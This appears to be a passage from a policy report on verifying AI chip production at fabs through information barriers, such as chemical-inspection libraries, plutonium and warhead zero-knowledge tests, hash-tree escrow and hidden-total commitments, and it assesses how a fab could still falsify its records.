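Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, counted 68 sampling missions to Schedule 2 plants by July 2014. Another 55 industry inspections involved sampling from 2015 to 2024, bringing the total to more than 120. The restricted mode is optional, so some of these inspections may not have used it, but probably no other information barrier has been available for so many visits to commercial plants.

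In 2002 IUPAC, the international union of chemists, called comparison with a fixed library "very non-intrusive", but noted that confidentiality rules would rarely let inspectors use their instruments' full capabilities. OPCW's laboratory says that the restricted mode can stop its chemists from fully identifying a sample's contents. The laboratory regards impurities and false positives as its biggest challenge, because wrongly reporting a banned chemical could have serious political consequences.

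A chemical that isn't in the library can also go unnoticed. The library grew from just over 1,000 compounds in 2002 to more than 5,000 by 2014, but the treaty's lists left out the novichok nerve agents, as IUPAC pointed out in 2002. Governments added some of these only after an attacker used one to poison Sergei Skripal. A barrier in a fab would have the same weakness. If it counted only packages, for example, a chipmaker could put four dies in each package instead of two without changing the count.

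### A plutonium detector built by both sides

Britain and Norway have worked since 2007 on a barrier that both could trust. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a device that checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade. Gamma rays from the plutonium reveal its mix of isotopes, but a country may want to keep the exact mix in its warheads secret. The device therefore shows only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

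The two countries designed it together from ordinary electronic parts. They wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but a compiler must translate for the machine. The other is in assembly code, which is harder to read but closer to the instructions the machine runs.

In autumn 2012 the team tested the device at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples with various isotope ratios. They then improved the calculation and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. In a real inspection, where the true ratio is unknown, it is harder to know how far to trust a pass. Norway and the United Kingdom still described the device as a "research tool" in 2015.

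In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played the inspectors, and one of their tasks was to plan how to use a detector with a barrier. The British hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians therefore couldn't judge whether the detector would work on the container, or whether something in the building could make it give a false reading, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Similarly, a wafer counter in a fab would be of little use if inspectors knew too little about the building to rule out that wafers could bypass it. The fab would have to show inspectors some of its layout before an instrument could take their place.

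### Warhead tests that never record the secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs began as mathematics, but Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built one with neutrons, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. The host claims that several warheads are identical, and the inspectors already trust one of them, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons that pass through a warhead form a pattern on the detectors behind it. The pattern would reveal the design, so nobody may see it.

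The host gets around this by privately loading each detector in advance with the number of counts that a genuine warhead will block. Suppose each detector would record 1,200 counts with nothing in the way. The host preloads 500 counts on a detector that will receive 700 through a genuine warhead, and 300 on one that will receive 900. After the test, every detector behind a genuine warhead shows about 1,200, so the inspectors learn only that the item matched.

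A cheating host could prepare detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which item, including the warhead they trust. If there are n items and a mismatched one passes with probability β, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most:

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β of 10%, this is 19%, and repeating the test lowers it.

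The experiment used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. The detectors were seven tubes of gel in which neutrons make bubbles, so there were no detector electronics for anyone to tamper with. The P value in the table is the chance that an item identical to the target would show at least as large a difference in the measurement as the tested item did.

| Item tested | P value |
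|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The aluminium substitution would fail the test if the parties accepted a 5% false-alarm rate but pass if they insisted on 1%. Five arrangements are also too few to show how often the method would be wrong in practice. The counts for the identical item scattered around the target and revealed nothing about the pattern of cubes, but the counts for the altered items revealed part of it. Philippe and colleagues think this could deter cheating, but an honest host who made a mistake in preparing the detectors could reveal secrets in the same way.

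Vavrek and colleagues tested another method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A beam of high-energy photons goes through the item and then strikes a foil containing secret amounts of the same materials. Each isotope absorbs photons at particular energies, so uranium in the item weakens the uranium signal from the foil. The inspectors see this signal but can't easily work out what is in the item, because they don't know what is in the foil. They can still compare it with the signal from a trusted item:

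difference = (signal from item − signal from trusted item) / combined uncertainty

The team used depleted uranium as a stand-in for a warhead and made fakes by replacing some or all of it with lead. With the alarm threshold set at 3, the test classified every item correctly. Fakes with all the uranium replaced scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and one with half replaced scored 4.6. A genuine item scored 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed overnight. Raising the threshold to 5 to avoid accusing honest hosts would have missed the fake with half its uranium replaced.

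Each item took about an hour, but the stand-ins were much thinner than real warheads. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing around $5 million would need 15 minutes to five hours for each view of a realistic warhead. Their method is not strictly zero-knowledge, since inspectors receive a disguised spectrum and might infer something from it. The host can reduce that risk by adding plates whose thickness the inspectors don't know, so that they could estimate only an upper limit.

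They judge any such method by whether it passes every genuine item, catches every fake, and reveals nothing but the verdict. The same requirements would suit a chip count just as well.

### How a count exposes the yield

Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers with 60 chip sites each and ships 42,000 good chips. Its yield is:

42,000 / (1,000 × 60) = 70%

Anyone who measures a finished chip can estimate how many fit on a wafer, and inspectors who track chips to data centres will know how many the fab shipped. If they also learned how many wafers the fab started, they could estimate its yield. To keep the yield secret, the barrier has to begin at the wafer counter, which must pass its total to another machine without displaying it.

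The check itself doesn't require anyone to know the yield. It asks only whether this is true:

chip sites started = good chips + scrapped dies + dies still in production + dies used up in testing

In the example, the 60,000 sites equal 42,000 good chips plus 18,000 scrapped dies, if no dies are unfinished or used up. If the yield were 80% instead of 70%, there would be 48,000 good chips and 12,000 scrapped dies, and the answer would still be "match". An honest fab always gets that answer, so inspectors learn nothing about its yield, much as the even bubble counts revealed nothing about the cubes.

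This protection disappears if inspectors can choose the question. An inspector who could ask whether the yield was above 50%, then above 75%, halving the remaining range each time, would know it to within one percentage point after seven answers. The agreement should therefore fix in advance the question and how often inspectors may ask it.

The parties also need a tolerance, because wafers break and records contain mistakes. A tolerance of 1% would let this fab hide 600 dies a month, or 7,200 a year, without failing the test. Dies can be counted individually, unlike the gas in an enrichment plant, so the tolerance could be much tighter if the fab kept its broken wafers for inspectors to see. The device could also check the total discrepancy for the year so far against a limit smaller than twelve times the monthly tolerance.

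### Fixing the records in advance

If a fab could edit its records after learning what inspectors would check, it could always make the records match what they would find. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way to prevent this for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but the American military could also use such a list to choose bombing targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

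The method relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the record or find a different record that gives the same string. North Korea would hash the entry for each site, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single string remained. The final string of this structure, called a Merkle tree, commits North Korea to every entry. To reveal one site, it would supply that entry and one hash from each level of the tree, which would let inspectors check the entry without learning anything about the others.

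A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month in batches, or lots, of 25 would have 40 lots to record. A hash tree with 64 places could hold them, and the fab would open one lot by disclosing its record and six hashes. The fab would commit to the number of wafers in each lot when the lot started, and to the test results as soon as it had them.

Each record also needs a secret random number. Without one, inspectors could hash every possible yield from 0% to 100% and see which hash matched the fab's. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the inspecting side, to prove that the host made the commitment after receiving that number. They also suggest combining two hash functions, one trusted and chosen by each side, so that the result stays secure if either function does. That would be useful if the United States and China distrusted each other's standards.

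#### Opening a few lots

Inspectors would then choose lots at random and compare the records with the wafers, which stay in the fab for months. If five of the 40 records are false, opening eight lots gives inspectors a 69% chance of choosing at least one false record. If the fab cheats on the same scale for three months, the chance rises to 97%.

Opening complete records would partly reveal what the fab wants to keep secret, because the test results from eight lots would give a good estimate of the yield. To avoid this, an escrow entry can have several levels that the host opens separately, so inspectors might see the number of wafers in a lot but not the test results. The share of empty places in the tree would also indicate roughly how many lots the fab had started, so a device should choose from the occupied places without disclosing how many there are.

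The tree also helps inspectors detect lots that the fab never recorded. In the North Korean design, every point on a map grid has its own place in the tree, even if the point has no site. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared one there. A fab could assign places by box number or chip serial number in the same way. An inspector who noticed a box in the clean room, or bought a chip from an ordinary seller, could then demand its record.

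### Adding up the totals without showing them

The fab could load all its records into a computer that both sides had examined. The computer would hash the records again to confirm they were the ones the fab had committed to, add up the totals, and turn on a green or red light. It should be much easier to trust than a warhead detector because it only does arithmetic, and any correctly built machine must get the same result from the same records. Each side could supply a machine, and the fab would pass only if both showed green.

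The fab could keep both machines in a shielded room and destroy their memories afterwards. The inspectors would watch the lights, which should come on at a fixed time because a rigged machine could otherwise reveal a number through the length of its delay. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure for repeating AI workloads "a tall order", but a machine that adds up 60,000 entries could be far simpler and slower.

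A mathematical zero-knowledge proof would avoid the shared machine altogether. The fab would produce the proof on its own computers and the inspectors would check it on theirs. It needs a kind of commitment that people can add up without opening, which hashes don't allow. The usual one for a number x is:

C(x) = g^x × h^r

Here r is a secret random number, and g and h are public numbers chosen so that nobody knows how one relates to the other. The calculation uses a form of arithmetic in which working backwards is infeasible. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

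C(x) × C(y) = C(x + y)

Inspectors could therefore combine the fab's commitments into a single commitment to the difference between the two sides of the balance. The fab would then prove that this difference was within the tolerance without revealing its size. The digital currency Monero has used this approach since 2017 to confirm that the money going into each payment equals the money coming out, while hiding the amounts.

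A fab would have to prove that no entry was negative, because otherwise it could cancel out 200 hidden wafers by entering minus 200 elsewhere. The same kind of proof could show that output was below a cap without revealing the total, though inspectors who followed every chip to a data centre would know the total anyway. The fab should also add empty lots to keep the list the same length every month, because the number of lots would otherwise reveal wafer starts.

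Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any method that doesn't leak sensitive information, including secure processors attached to AI chips. Negotiators should find out which kind they are being offered, because a secure processor, unlike a mathematical proof, requires trust in whoever built it.

### What false records would defeat

Inspectors cannot use any of this mathematics to check whether a record was true when the fab wrote it. The totals would still match if the fab in the example made 48,000 good chips but recorded 6,000 of them as scrap, or if it ran 200 extra wafers and did not record them.

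The random scrap tests suggested earlier would expose the false scrap entries. A third of the 18,000 dies recorded as scrap would be good chips that the fab had sold or hidden. If the device picked 20 scrap entries at random and the fab had to produce those dies, the chance of missing every false entry would be about 0.03%. The fab could try to substitute failed dies from undeclared wafers, so it should mark each scrapped die with its wafer number and position before the device picks.

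| Step | What it proves | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The fab commits to its records | It fixed them before inspectors chose what to check | Records that were false from the start |
| Inspectors open random lots | Those records match the wafers in the boxes | Lots with no record |
| Inspectors ask about a box or chip they have found | The fab did or didn't record it | Chips that nobody finds |
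| A device or proof compares the totals | The recorded numbers balance within the tolerance | Good dies recorded as scrap, or unrecorded wafers |
| Inspectors test random scrap | Dies recorded as scrap don't work | Substituted dies, or unrecorded wafers |
| A sealed counter records new wafers | How many wafers passed that point | A route around the counter |

The problem that appears most often in the table is unrecorded wafers, and cryptography can't solve it. Someone has to check the building, and an instrument that the fab can't secretly alter has to count the wafers.

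A "no match" would also need a follow-up. Chemical inspectors who can't complete a mass balance have usually seen enough of the records to ask sensible questions, but inspectors who saw only "no match" wouldn't know whether they had found smuggling or a typing error. The agreement could let the fab correct mistakes within a few days, with the original commitment kept for comparison. If the totals still didn't match, the device could identify the lots responsible, and the fab would open those completely to inspectors, losing some secrecy but only for lots it couldn't explain.

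### Wafer counts from the production machines

The machines in a modern fab already count wafers, and they exchange messages with the fab's central computer under SEMI standards. Under the E87 standard, a machine reads the identity of each box of wafers and reports which slots contain wafers. Under E90, it tracks each wafer as it moves through the machine. Other messages include the recipe's name and readings such as temperature and pressure.

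SEMI's newer data-collection standards let several computers connect to a machine, each with its own permissions. In principle, an inspectorate could have an account that received only the wafer count. Fabs use these standards every day, but no one seems to have published a trial of a filter that would make the data safe to give to inspectors.

Even with the recipe fields removed, an inspector could work out the number of printed layers from the number of wafer starts and the counts from every lithography machine. The times and order of the messages would also reveal much of the process flow, as a camera recording of the whole room would. The filter should therefore take data from one place that every wafer passes once, such as the station that first loads new wafers into the fab's boxes. It should report weekly totals instead of individual times, and send them to the balance device rather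 than to an inspector. It should also replace box and lot names, which may contain product codes.

An independent laboratory like those that evaluate smartcard fabs would be a better choice to certify the filter than the fab, the toolmaker or SEMI. The fab can't certify it alone because it is the party under inspection. The toolmaker understands the machine best and wants to protect its own secrets, but the fab is its customer. SEMI writes standards and doesn't run inspections. Experts from both sides would read the filter's code with the laboratory, as Britain and Norway did with their detector. They would all have to repeat at least some of the work whenever the toolmaker updated the machine's software.

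The laboratory would also have to check where the filter gets its data. The older message standard has no built-in encryption or way to verify the sender, so another computer on the fab's network could send false counts. Attaching the filter directly to the machine would make this harder, and the machine could sign its counts with a digital key. But the fab could still tamper with the machine or load wafers somewhere else. An independent scale or camera at the same station would provide a check, as long as its readings also went only to the balance device.

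### What is ready and what is only an idea

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Software that reports only listed chemicals | Available to chemical inspectors |
| Pass-or-fail plutonium detector | Tested on real plutonium, as a research tool |
| Comparisons of warheads that hide the design | Tested in laboratories on stand-ins |
| Hash commitments and proofs about hidden totals | In everyday use in computing and digital currencies |
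| Escrow for treaty declarations | A proposal |
| Wafer counts from machines | In everyday use, but only by fabs |
| A certified filter for those counts | An idea |
| A hidden-total balance for a fab | An idea, inferred from the escrow and the way fabs work |

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to track individual warheads while keeping sensitive details secret. It argues that this kind of secrecy is compatible with enforcing treaty rules. That is plausible for the records, but a passport is useful only if inspectors can reliably match it to the right object. Chips have an advantage here because each can carry an identity key and answer a challenge itself, though only after the fab has finished it.

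No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested zero-knowledge proofs or signed machine counts on a working chip line. A first trial could be run without a treaty or AI chips at a smartcard fab, which already has to account for its rejects. The fab could run the balance for a few months while a separate team planted errors in the records and removed some dies. The trial would show how many of these changes the system caught, how often it raised a false alarm, and whether outside engineers could guess the yield from its output.
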